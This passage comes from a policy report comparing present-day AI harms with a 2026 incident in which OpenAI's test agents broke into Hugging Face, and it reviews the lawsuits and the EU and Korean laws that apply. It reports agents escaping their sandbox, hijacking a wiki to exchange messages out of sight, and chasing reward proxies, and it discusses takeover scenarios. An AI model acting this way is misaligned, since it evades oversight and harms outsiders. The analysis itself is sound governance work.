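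OpenAI's own account of May, June and early July gives this theory considerable support. The company could argue in its defence that it repaired the weaknesses it had found and that the agents then exploited a new one. But courts usually ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not every step leading to it. Agents had already reached the internet in May and taken over an internal server in June, so another escape was a realistic possibility.

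The suit relies on two older areas of law. One is California's Unfair Competition Law, which Bonta says OpenAI violated by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models. A court can assess this claim by comparing the company's assurances with its conduct, without deciding how dangerous AI is in general.

The other is public nuisance, which normally concerns harm to the public. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes knowing it was dangerous. Lead paint was in homes across the state, whereas the July attack mainly harmed one company. Bonta therefore needs to show that OpenAI's testing endangers the public more widely, and he argues that anything connected to the internet could be at risk.

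He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the conduct. He is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The total would depend on how the court counted violations. Each defendant would owe $200,000 for 80 violations, or $44 million if the court counted each of the 17,600 hostile actions separately. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either sum.

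OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published detailed reports, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. Bonta disputes that it cooperated, saying OpenAI answered his subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages. Other companies' models have also hacked real systems in tests, which supports OpenAI's point that it is not the only lab with this problem. But if every major lab knew about the problem, the harm was easier to foresee. No court has yet ruled on any of these claims.

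### Who should respond?

In November, scholars at Harvard Law School's Rappaport Forum discussed what the attack shows about how government should act (Harvard Law Today, *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?*, 2026). People outside the forum have proposed several answers.

Bolt (2026) reports in *Even After an AI Cyberattack* that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thinks existing cyber laws are probably sufficient. His view carries some weight because his company was the victim, although a platform that hosts AI models also has an interest in avoiding new rules. However, Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally gain access without permission. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended its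 agents to enter Hugging Face's servers, so prosecutors could struggle to use the statute even if the company had been careless.

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, two members of Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to slow or shut them down, and let federal officials intervene in an emergency. The ability to slow or shut down the system would have done little in July, because OpenAI didn't know there was anything to stop. In June, its staff had known about a problem but let the test continue.

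Others put more emphasis on learning about incidents quickly. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), an article from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, the commentator Laseter warns that badly designed rules could discourage companies from reporting problems voluntarily. Lawsuits could have the same effect. Bonta uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it, and another company's lawyers might conclude that publishing less is safer. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues for mandatory reporting, partly because companies may be reluctant to disclose serious incidents. Some state laws on frontier models now require certain kinds of reports.

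## How the harms differ and where they share causes

Of the four cases, the sepsis alarm used the simplest software and had the clearest potential to cause deaths. The July 2026 break-in involved the most advanced software, but Hugging Face was able to repair most of the damage.

| | Sepsis alarm | Automated hiring | Platform pay | July 2026 break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the harm occurs | Daily, across many hospitals | Unknown, but the tools handle huge numbers of applications | Every shift | One large attack and several other known incidents |
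| How large one event can be | One patient's death | One lost job, or many if employers share a tool | One driver's whole income from the app | One company's servers in July, potentially far more |
| Strength of the evidence | Strong on missed cases, weak on deaths | Strong that models can be biased, but no finding yet on Workday | Good on falling pay, weaker on the cause | Strong on what happened, weak on the odds of a catastrophe |
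| Who suffers | Patients | Applicants, especially from protected groups | Drivers | Outsiders with no part in the tests |
| Whether anyone can undo it | No, if the patient dies | Partly, through compensation | Mostly, through back pay and reinstatement | Mostly, though nobody can recall copied data |
| Who could have prevented it | Epic and the hospitals | The vendor and the employers | Uber, or lawmakers | OpenAI |
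| Whether the system worked as intended | No | Disputed | Largely yes | The agents were capable, but OpenAI's controls failed |

The harm in the frontier case was easier to reverse than the harm from a missed case of sepsis can be. The argument for treating frontier models specially therefore rests on the harm a later incident could cause. Evidence about that potential harm varies a great deal even among frontier risks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which draws on incident records up to August 2026, gives different risks different ratings for both evidence and severity.

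The last row matters for prevention, because better testing can't fix software that does what its owner wants at somebody else's expense.

### What "near-term" and "long-term" mix together

Prunkl and Whittlestone find that these labels mix together four things, each a matter of degree: capability, impact, certainty and extremity. "Long-term" can refer to capability, meaning that the AI is far off, or to impact, meaning that its effects are. Certainty and extremity are closer to motives, because they help explain why researchers choose one problem over another. Researchers who want to prevent the largest harms usually have to accept some speculation, while those who want solid evidence tend to study systems already in use. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that this tension may be a central reason the field split into two camps.

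The sepsis alarm fits the usual idea of a near-term problem on all four counts. It used old technology, its effects were immediate, researchers measured its errors well, and each error affected one patient. Platform pay fits almost as well. Hiring is harder to classify, because a run of rejections may affect a career for decades and there is little evidence about any particular product.

The July break-in fits neither label, because very advanced agents had immediate effects. The catastrophe that people fear after it would be extreme, but it is highly uncertain and its timing is unknown. The two share only advanced capability, and calling both "long-term" groups a recorded event with a forecast.

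The labels also hide problems that fall between them. Prunkl and Whittlestone's examples include how today's heavy use of personal data might gradually change people's expectations of privacy, and what whole industries could look like after five or ten more years of current trends.

Another source of disagreement is whether anyone can usefully work on a problem yet. In 2015 the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody had set foot. That objection is weaker for loss of control now that investigators have transcripts of agents breaking out of a test.

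Prunkl and Whittlestone set out to describe research priorities, and their four dimensions don't account for conflicts of interest. The dimensions put the sepsis alarm and Uber's pay system close together because both use ordinary technology and have immediate effects. But a more accurate alarm would help patients, while a more accurate pay system might help only Uber.

People also still divide AI risks in two, sometimes with good reason. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, a study of AI policy in Africa, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) cite the warning about labels but still separate "proximate" risks, such as bias and disinformation, from "structural" ones, such as concentrated power. They argue that national regulators can do a good deal about bias, but that concentrated power calls for international cooperation. This division is more useful to a government than one based on date because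 it sorts risks by who can respond to them.

### Same expected loss, different problems

Risk managers often multiply the probability of a loss by its size to get the expected loss, which is the average over many repetitions. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, suggest that the two camps could argue more productively if they placed each risk on a grid of likelihood and impact. On their own grid, which they call tentative, human extinction has a low likelihood and a very high impact, while bias has an extremely high likelihood and a lower impact.

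Two risks can have the same expected loss and still need very different handling. As an invented example, suppose that hiring or credit software makes 10 million decisions a year, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of wrongly costing someone £1,000. Suppose also that a frontier model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a £1 trillion disaster. Both have an expected loss of £1 billion a year, but the software would cause close to that amount every year, while the model would probably cause no disaster in any given year.

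| | Faulty decisions | Disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | £1 billion | £1 billion |
| Actual loss in a typical year | £998 million to £1,002 million | Nothing |
| Loss in the worst year of 1,000 | Slightly over £1 billion | About £1 trillion |
| Chance of ten years without any loss | Effectively zero | 99% |

For the faulty decisions, the average is a good guide. An analyst with one year of records could estimate the annual losses to within about 0.2% and see whether a new rule had reduced them. For the disaster, ten years of records would probably contain no losses, and the analyst could learn little from them about the danger. Even if the annual chance were 1 in 100, ten times higher than assumed, ten years without a disaster would still be 90% likely.

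Insurance works for the faulty decisions because the losses arrive steadily. A premium of £100 per decision, plus the insurer's costs, would cover each year's claims. An insurer covering the disaster could also collect £1 billion a year, but after ten years it would have only 1% of what it might owe. It can't spread the risk over many similar customers because there is only one enormous loss. Sætra and Danaher note that transferring a risk to somebody else can solve a company's problem but not society's.

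Compensation after the event has a similar weakness. A company worth £50 billion can't pay for a £1 trillion disaster, however clearly a court finds it liable. It also has too little reason to prevent one, because the most it can lose is a twentieth of the harm. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. And if the disaster kills many people, no payment can compensate them.

Frequent small losses are easier to deal with only if victims know that software harmed them, and rejected job applicants often don't. A loss of £1,000 may also be too small to justify a lawyer unless many people can sue together. The losses also stop being independent if the same tool makes the same mistake for many employers, and a single fault could then double a year's claims.

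Averages can also hide who is harmed. In the example, the million faulty decisions might all fall on the same 100,000 people, who would each lose £10,000, while the average loss per decision would still be £100. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) makes this point about how developers evaluate AI. In one study it cites, the link between social media use and wellbeing was positive for some adolescents, negative for others, and small or absent for the rest.

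The calculation isn't enough to decide which risk deserves more attention. The figure for the disaster depends on a probability that nobody has measured. If the chance were 1 in 100,000 a year, the expected loss would fall to £10 million. People can also reasonably think that a loss from which society never recovers is worse than losses of the same total size spread over many years. Sætra and Danaher acknowledge that some critics regard even the choice of which risks to quantify as political.

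### Do the harms share a cause?

One argument for treating the two kinds of harm together is that they have the same technical origin. Developers can't directly specify what people want, so they train or instruct systems to pursue a measurable proxy. The proxy is imperfect, and the system may behave unpredictably when conditions change.

Researchers have demonstrated both problems in simple experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which people gave AI systems feedback on their answers. The systems became better at convincing these people that their answers were correct, but did not give correct answers more often. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent in a game to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

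The argument fits the sepsis alarm well. Epic wanted to predict sepsis but trained its model on billing codes and the time a clinician acted. The model came to rely partly on doctors' suspicions of sepsis, and it did worse in hospitals with different patients.

It also fits the break-in, though the details differ. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking ability inside a sandbox, and the agents pursued the score. Some agents had impossible tasks and could communicate with one another, which OpenAI had not planned. Their behaviour may have been partly a response to these new conditions, but earlier training may also have encouraged it.

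Epic's alarm became less able to do its job when conditions changed, whereas the agents remained highly able, like the agent that navigated skilfully to the wrong place, but used their ability for something OpenAI did not want. A more capable model may fix the first problem but worsen the second. Epic largely fixed its alarm with better labels and a larger model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, early evidence suggests that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flaws in the feedback they receive. Penalising them for it can also teach them to hide what they are doing.

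In hiring, the argument explains only part of the harm. Past hiring decisions are a poor proxy for good work, and a model that learns from them may repeat old prejudices. Unpredictability matters too. Karvonen and Marks found that adding realistic details to the prompt made instructions against bias stop working. But a better proxy would not settle which of the conflicting measures of fairness an employer should meet.

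The argument hardly applies to platform pay. Uber may be able to measure what it wants quite well, and the software may deliver it, but drivers want something else. Profit may be a poor stand-in for the public good, but that objection would apply to almost any harmful business decision, with or without AI.

A less technical cause shared by all four cases is that the organisation best placed to find or prevent the harm did not bear most of it. Hospitals could test the alarm, but patients faced the consequences of a missed diagnosis. Workday, Uber and OpenAI each knew far more about their systems than the applicants, drivers or outside company affected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers have incentives to keep important information private, and that competition can push them to put speed ahead of managing risk. Both observations would also apply to much simpler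 software than the report covers.

### Could ordinary harms add up to a catastrophe?

The two kinds of harm might also be linked by their consequences. An existential risk is one that could lead to human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes a "decisive" route to such an outcome, in which one overwhelming event causes it, from an "accumulative" route, in which many smaller disruptions make it possible.

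The decisive argument has three premises. The first is that somebody builds a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, that has a harmful goal or pursues a harmless one by harmful means. In a well-known thought experiment, a system told to make paperclips takes over more and more resources and removes the people who might switch it off. The second premise is that the system can reach most of the economy and infrastructure because these are so closely connected. The third is that nothing can stop the system, since each gain in resources makes the next one easier.

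Every premise is open to challenge. Nobody has built such a system, and experts disagree about whether anyone will. Deployers can also limit a system's reach by restricting its access and permissions. The July break-in showed that limits can fail, since the agents got past those OpenAI had set. But Hugging Face shut the intrusion down without OpenAI's help, which is some evidence that defenders can respond, although a superintelligent attacker would be much harder to stop.

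According to the accumulative argument, AI could cause society to collapse permanently even without superintelligence. In this account, many AI systems each cause limited damage, for instance by spreading false information, weakening security or destroying jobs, and this damage spreads to connected parts of society. The disruptions then reinforce one another, and institutions gradually lose their ability to recover. Eventually, a shock that a healthy society could have survived causes the collapse.

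Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance is everywhere, and people can no longer tell real information from fake. AI-driven cyberattacks then cause blackouts on three continents. Markets crash, distrust prevents a coordinated response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

The first premise is the best supported, since AI systems clearly cause limited harm. Kasirzadeh accepts that not every such harm could contribute to a catastrophe, and it is hard to see how a poor sepsis alarm would. But false information or mass unemployment could plausibly weaken a whole society.

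The premises about spreading and reinforcement are more doubtful. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh describes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out people's resistance. The cases in this report partly support his objection. Drivers went to court and won access to information, Epic replaced its model after criticism, and governments adopted a treaty on platform work. None of these responses was quick or complete, but they show that harm can prompt people to correct it. Jedlička still does not conclude that the future is safe, because he thinks fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious social conflict.

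Permanent collapse is the hardest premise to defend. Kasirzadeh recognises that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, but replies that today's world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That example supports rapid spread but not permanence, because economies recovered from the pandemic. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even a severe catastrophe may leave recovery possible, so an existential argument also needs a reason why humanity would lose its options for good.

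Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity a strength, because it is realistic and gives researchers a reason to look for early warning signs. But she leaves open how to calculate the combined risk or recognise a dangerous threshold. She says only that she sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative argument less plausible than the decisive one.

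The trigger in her scenario is also a frontier risk, since few ordinary systems could black out three continents. The scenario therefore better supports the claim that ordinary harms could make a frontier disaster worse. A country whose people distrust official information would probably cope less well with a major cyberattack. This weaker claim doesn't require permanent collapse, and it still gives people worried about catastrophe a reason to care about present-day harm.

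Other accounts describe harm that builds up without a sudden trigger. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes people slowly losing influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over more of the work that made institutions depend on them. Li and colleagues focus on gradual harm that may not threaten civilisation, such as the effect of a chatbot repeatedly confirming a user's distrust of others. The pattern could be harmful even if each reply is acceptable. Such harm is hard to notice because there is no single incident, and hard to attribute because isolation may lead people to use chatbots as well as result from using them. Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis to test.

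### How two classifications place the cases

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks from general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both unreliable answers and loss of control, so a chatbot's bad medical advice and an agent that escapes supervision fall in the same category. Systemic risks, such as effects on jobs, come from the widespread use of AI across society. The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" differently.

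The report covers less ordinary harm than this structure suggests. The 2025 edition covered bias, but the 2026 edition leaves it out to focus on risks emerging at the frontier. The sepsis alarm is also outside the report's scope because it was not a general-purpose system. The section on jobs is mainly about automation and employment, so little of it applies to a driver whose work has become worse.

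Even the break-in is hard to classify. The report classes cyberattacks as malicious use, but nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. It reserves "loss of control" for systems that nobody has a clear way to bring back under control, whereas OpenAI could have stopped its agents if it had understood what they were doing. The report's evidence dates from before December 2025. At that time, models that tried to undermine oversight in laboratory tests usually failed in basic ways or were caught.

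MIT's *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is broader. It collects risks from existing frameworks, and its 2026 version covers 1,725 risks from 74 of them. It sorts these into seven domains with 24 subdomains, which cover all four cases. The sepsis alarm belongs under lack of capability or robustness, biased hiring under discrimination and unequal performance, and platform pay under inequality and declining job quality. The break-in fits several subdomains, including AI that pursues its own goals, dangerous capabilities and risks from multiple agents.

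A second scheme in the Repository classifies causes by whether a human or an AI system is responsible, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Platform pay is a fairly clear case of a human decision with expected effects after deployment. The break-in is harder to classify because the agents meant to get into Hugging Face, but OpenAI did not intend them to.

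The counts also show gaps in what researchers had been looking for. Only 13% of the risks concerned the period before deployment, which is when the July attack took place. Only 7% of the frameworks mentioned risks from multiple agents, although hundreds of agents working together were central to that attack. On average, a framework covered eight of the 24 subdomains.

The Repository therefore shows that one vocabulary can describe both kinds of harm. It is little help in choosing between them, because Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk is. They also did not record how risks interact, which anyone testing the accumulative argument would most need to know.

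## One law for both: the EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act

The EU's AI Act covers both kinds of harm because legislators added rules for models to a draft that dealt almost entirely with uses. The European Commission published that draft in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. The draft sorted AI systems by what people use them for, and the final law keeps that structure.

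According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, the law bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk systems, such as CV-sorting software, are legal if the companies that make and use them meet a long list of duties. A third tier requires transparency, such as telling users that a chatbot is not a person. The Act imposes no rules on most other systems.

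General-purpose models did not fit these tiers, because people use the same model to write poems, rank job applicants and look for security holes. In 2022 and 2023, national governments and the European Parliament each added rules for these models to their versions of the draft. France, Germany and Italy then opposed binding rules for the models themselves, partly because they feared holding back European developers. Under the compromise of December 2023, developers of all general-purpose models have modest duties, and developers of the most powerful models have heavier ones. The Act became law in 2024.

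A hiring tool built on a frontier model can therefore fall under both sets of rules. The tool's vendor is responsible for one set and the model's developer for the other.

### Duties for a hiring tool

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. Once the rules apply, a vendor such as Workday will have to manage the tool's risks throughout its life, keep technical documentation, and design the tool so that it logs its activity and a person can oversee it. The vendor must also examine its data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and try to prevent them. Before selling a hiring tool, the vendor must assess its own compliance, which no outside body has to check, and register the tool in an EU database.

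Some tools on the list are exempt from these duties because they only do a narrow or preparatory task. The exemption does not cover software that profiles individuals, so a tool that scores CVs would normally remain high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision.

An employer must also follow the vendor's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system. A rejected applicant, such as the woman whose CV scored below the cut-off, can ask the employer to explain what part the software played.

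The Act does not specify which of the conflicting measures of fairness to use. Technical standards may give vendors more guidance, but they are late. The 2026 amendment makes testing easier. Under the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), vendors and employers may in exceptional cases process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, if they strictly need it to find and correct bias. They must delete the data afterwards.

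Under the EU AI Act, public bodies that enforce equality law can also obtain a vendor's documentation through the national regulator. In *Mobley v. Workday*, by contrast, attorney-client privilege kept the company's bias tests from the plaintiffs. The EU's rule could help an equality body build a case, but it doesn't give applicants direct access to the documents.

### Duties for a frontier model

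The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from part of this. Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof.

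The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

These duties are much more open-ended than those for hiring tools. A hiring-tool vendor can test whether its software ranks accountants fairly, while a frontier developer has to consider everything people might do with its model and what the model might do on its own.

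The Act's definition of systemic risk limits this task somewhat. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale to the products that companies build on the models.

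### Where does discrimination belong?

Fundamental rights include the right not to suffer discrimination, so large-scale bias in a frontier model could seem to meet the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk. To comply with the Act, developers mostly rely on the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code requires them to assess only four named risks in every case, including cyber offence and loss of control. For any other risk, such as discrimination, the developer first decides whether the risk from its model is systemic.

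Discrimination was more prominent in earlier drafts of the Code. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of additional risks that developers could consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that a code of practice should not make protections voluntary when legislators had written them into law. The final version partly reverses this change by requiring developers to consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks.

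The disagreement is largely about the requirement that a systemic risk be specific to advanced capabilities. Hiring software can be biased without such capabilities, as Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool showed in the 2010s. Other parts of the Act also cover hiring software. The vendor and employer know the job and the applicants, while the model's developer usually doesn't.

On the other hand, the definition explicitly mentions fundamental rights, and thousands of products can inherit a bias from one popular model. A small vendor may be able to detect the bias but not retrain the model, which the developer can do.

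The first argument is a good reason to do most of the checking on the hiring tool. It is a weaker reason to let model developers skip testing for bias. They could, with little effort, test a model on CVs with swapped names before release, though this would not show how the model will affect a particular employer's applicants.

### The four cases under the Act

Applying the Act to the four cases shows where each would fall if it happened in the EU.

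| Case | Likely category | Who has the main duties | When they start | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alarm | High-risk medical device | Epic and the hospitals | August 2028 | Older versions can stay on sale |
| Automated hiring | High-risk use | The vendor and the employers | December 2027 | No agreed measure of fairness |
| Platform pay | High-risk use, at least for ratings and dismissals | Uber, as both developer and deployer | December 2027 | No rule on the level of pay or on waiting time |
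| July 2026 break-in | Model with systemic risk | OpenAI | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Tests before release may be exempt |

A sepsis alarm would normally be high-risk under the Act because it would count as a medical device that an outside body must assess. The Act's requirements fit this case well. Epic would have to use data suited to the hospitals where it planned to sell the alarm, test the alarm's accuracy, and state that accuracy in the instructions. An assessor could then ask why Epic took its definition of sepsis from billing codes.

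But Epic could have argued that its first alarm was not AI. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs. The first alarm used logistic regression, and the Commission's guidelines suggest that some systems based on this method are too simple to qualify. The guidelines aren't binding, and it would be strange to exempt a formula that can do the same harm as a more complicated model. Epic would find the argument harder to make for the second version, which uses decision trees.

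For platform work, the Act's high-risk list covers software that monitors and evaluates workers, decides on their dismissal or the terms of their work, or allocates tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. Uber's ratings and deactivations fit this description. Its trip allocation fits only if the software uses drivers' behaviour or traits. It is less clear whether the price of a single trip is one of the "terms" of a driver's work.

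Even if all of Uber's system is high-risk, the Act doesn't set drivers' pay or require the company to pay them for waiting. It doesn't limit the pace of work in a warehouse either. A vendor must manage risks to workers' health, which could include injuries from working too fast, but an employer can still set demanding targets. The Act lets governments pass laws that protect workers more strongly, and the EU has done so for people who work through platforms with the Platform Work Directive.

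### Does the Act cover the break-in?

The EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development of AI systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters's analysis from the Centre for European Policy, concludes that the break-in probably falls outside the duty to report serious incidents, because the test was internal and OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the damage.

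OpenAI's position is less secure than this suggests. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already a commercial product. The Act also requires developers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's "development", as well as from its sale or use. It would be odd to require this and then ignore everything that happens during development. One way to reconcile the two provisions is to read them as requiring a company to consider development risks once it has a model on the market, but not for a prototype it never sells.

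The exclusion also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory to gather reliable data. OpenAI's agents reached the real world by accident, so their escape doesn't fit that definition well.

Küsters compares the gap with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report incidents that happen before a model's release.

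OpenAI seems to have reported the break-in anyway. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier Euractiv report that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. A company may notify regulators out of caution, so this doesn't settle whether the law required OpenAI to report.

### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

The EU's rules for AI used in hiring and worker management were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, to 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original August deadline.

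Officials justified the delay by saying that the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were many of the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the rules. According to the regulation, keeping the original date would have raised costs without good reason. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese news outlet Yicai, supports at least the point about authorities. It cites a European Parliament briefing that only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their contact points by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025.

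Parliament approved the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and said it wanted to prevent legal uncertainty (European Parliament press release, *AI Act*, 2026). The amendment also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent.

The changes disappointed critics who think the Act is too strict. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU overregulates high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". On this view, companies will face much the same burden in December 2027 as they would have in 2026.

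Critics of the delay object that people lose protection in the meantime. The EU's data protection authorities raised concerns about postponing the core high-risk rules when legislators consulted them in January 2026. By November, civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement of the Act, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The delay matters more than the new dates suggest, because the Act largely exempts systems that are already on the market when the rules begin. If a vendor has lawfully sold one copy of a hiring tool in the EU before December 2027, it can keep selling that version without meeting the requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. This exemption gives vendors a reason to release products before the deadline and then avoid major improvements. It may not last long for hiring tools, many of which change often, but a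 hospital could use the same alarm for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

Applicants and workers still have other rights until then. EU discrimination law applies whether a person or a program makes the decision, and drivers have already used data protection law against Uber. But vendors don't yet have to look for problems before anyone complains, as the Act will require.

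### Enforcement against model developers

The amendment did not delay the rules for general-purpose models. Developers have had to follow them since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. That is sixteen months before the main duties for hiring tools take effect, but the dates alone don't show that concern about frontier models displaced concern about hiring tools.

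The Commission can demand documents, test models itself and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model in the EU or make the company withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission can fine a company for misleading answers as well as for breaking the main rules (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

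The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 developers received the requests, and those with the most powerful models had to answer extra questions about systemic risk. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the EU could recall models in extreme cases.

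Another incident exposed a weakness in the reporting rules. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts there over two months, using it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report, but that Regnier would not say when.

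The timing matters because the EU AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice allows five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The wiki takeover was an early sign of the behaviour behind the July attack, but it caused no measurable harm, so neither deadline clearly applied. Because these deadlines are tied to harm, regulators may not hear about such warning signs.

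When a report is due, it must include a root cause analysis that covers the outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Developers should also describe related patterns, such as near misses. This would bring out information like OpenAI's early warnings in May and June.

dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that by October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes this as an investigation that raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during tests. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient.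 The AI Office's questions concern security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

These steps are requests for information, which are much milder than a fine or a recall. But the Commission could not have demanded even this much in July, when the break-in happened. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act, complained at the time that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

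The AI Office may also be too small for the job. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that 36 people work in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. In May, five members of Parliament from different political groups warned that the Office had too few resources for its tasks. The Office had also struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Commission can now fine developers that refuse access, but it still needs people who can test the models and understand the results.

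### South Korea's lighter version

South Korea's AI Basic Act also combines use-based and model-based rules, but it requires much less of companies. Much of the law promotes the country's AI industry, and it has no list of banned practices.

Companies that offer high-impact AI must manage its risks, explain its results as far as technically possible, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records. The sepsis alarm and hiring software would probably count as high-impact under the law's list of uses. The law doesn't clearly cover pay on a ride-hailing platform, because its examples of decisions about individuals are hiring and loan assessments.

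The Korean Act also imposes duties on fewer organisations than the EU Act does. It regulates companies that develop AI or use it to offer products and services. Someone who only receives such a product is a "user". An employer that buys software to screen its own applicants, or a hospital that buys an alarm, may therefore have no duties, while the EU would treat both as deployers. Korean civil society groups have criticised the law for protecting these organisations as users while doing little for the people affected by their decisions.

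South Korea's safety duties apply to advanced models that are trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, and meet the law's other conditions. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be presumed to pose systemic risk under the EU act but would not fall under the Korean duties. A company whose model does fall under them must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents and report the results to the science ministry.

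The Korean Act may not cover an incident like the July break-in, even though it has no express exemption for tests before release. It applies to companies that provide AI, and building a prototype that nobody outside the company can use may not count as providing it.

The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The ministry would first order a company that neglects its safety duties to correct the problem, and could fine the company only if it ignored the order. For a large developer, the order and the bad publicity would matter far more than the fine.

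A light law lets regulators and companies learn how the categories work before mistakes become expensive, and it has allowed the government to start both sets of rules on the same day. But the fine gives a company little reason to comply if it thinks compliance will cost more than $20,000.

### How far each law is one framework

| Sense of "one framework" | EU | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| A single statute | Yes | Yes |
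| A single regulator | No | Mostly |
| A single test of serious risk | No | No |
| Shared legal tools | Partly | Partly |

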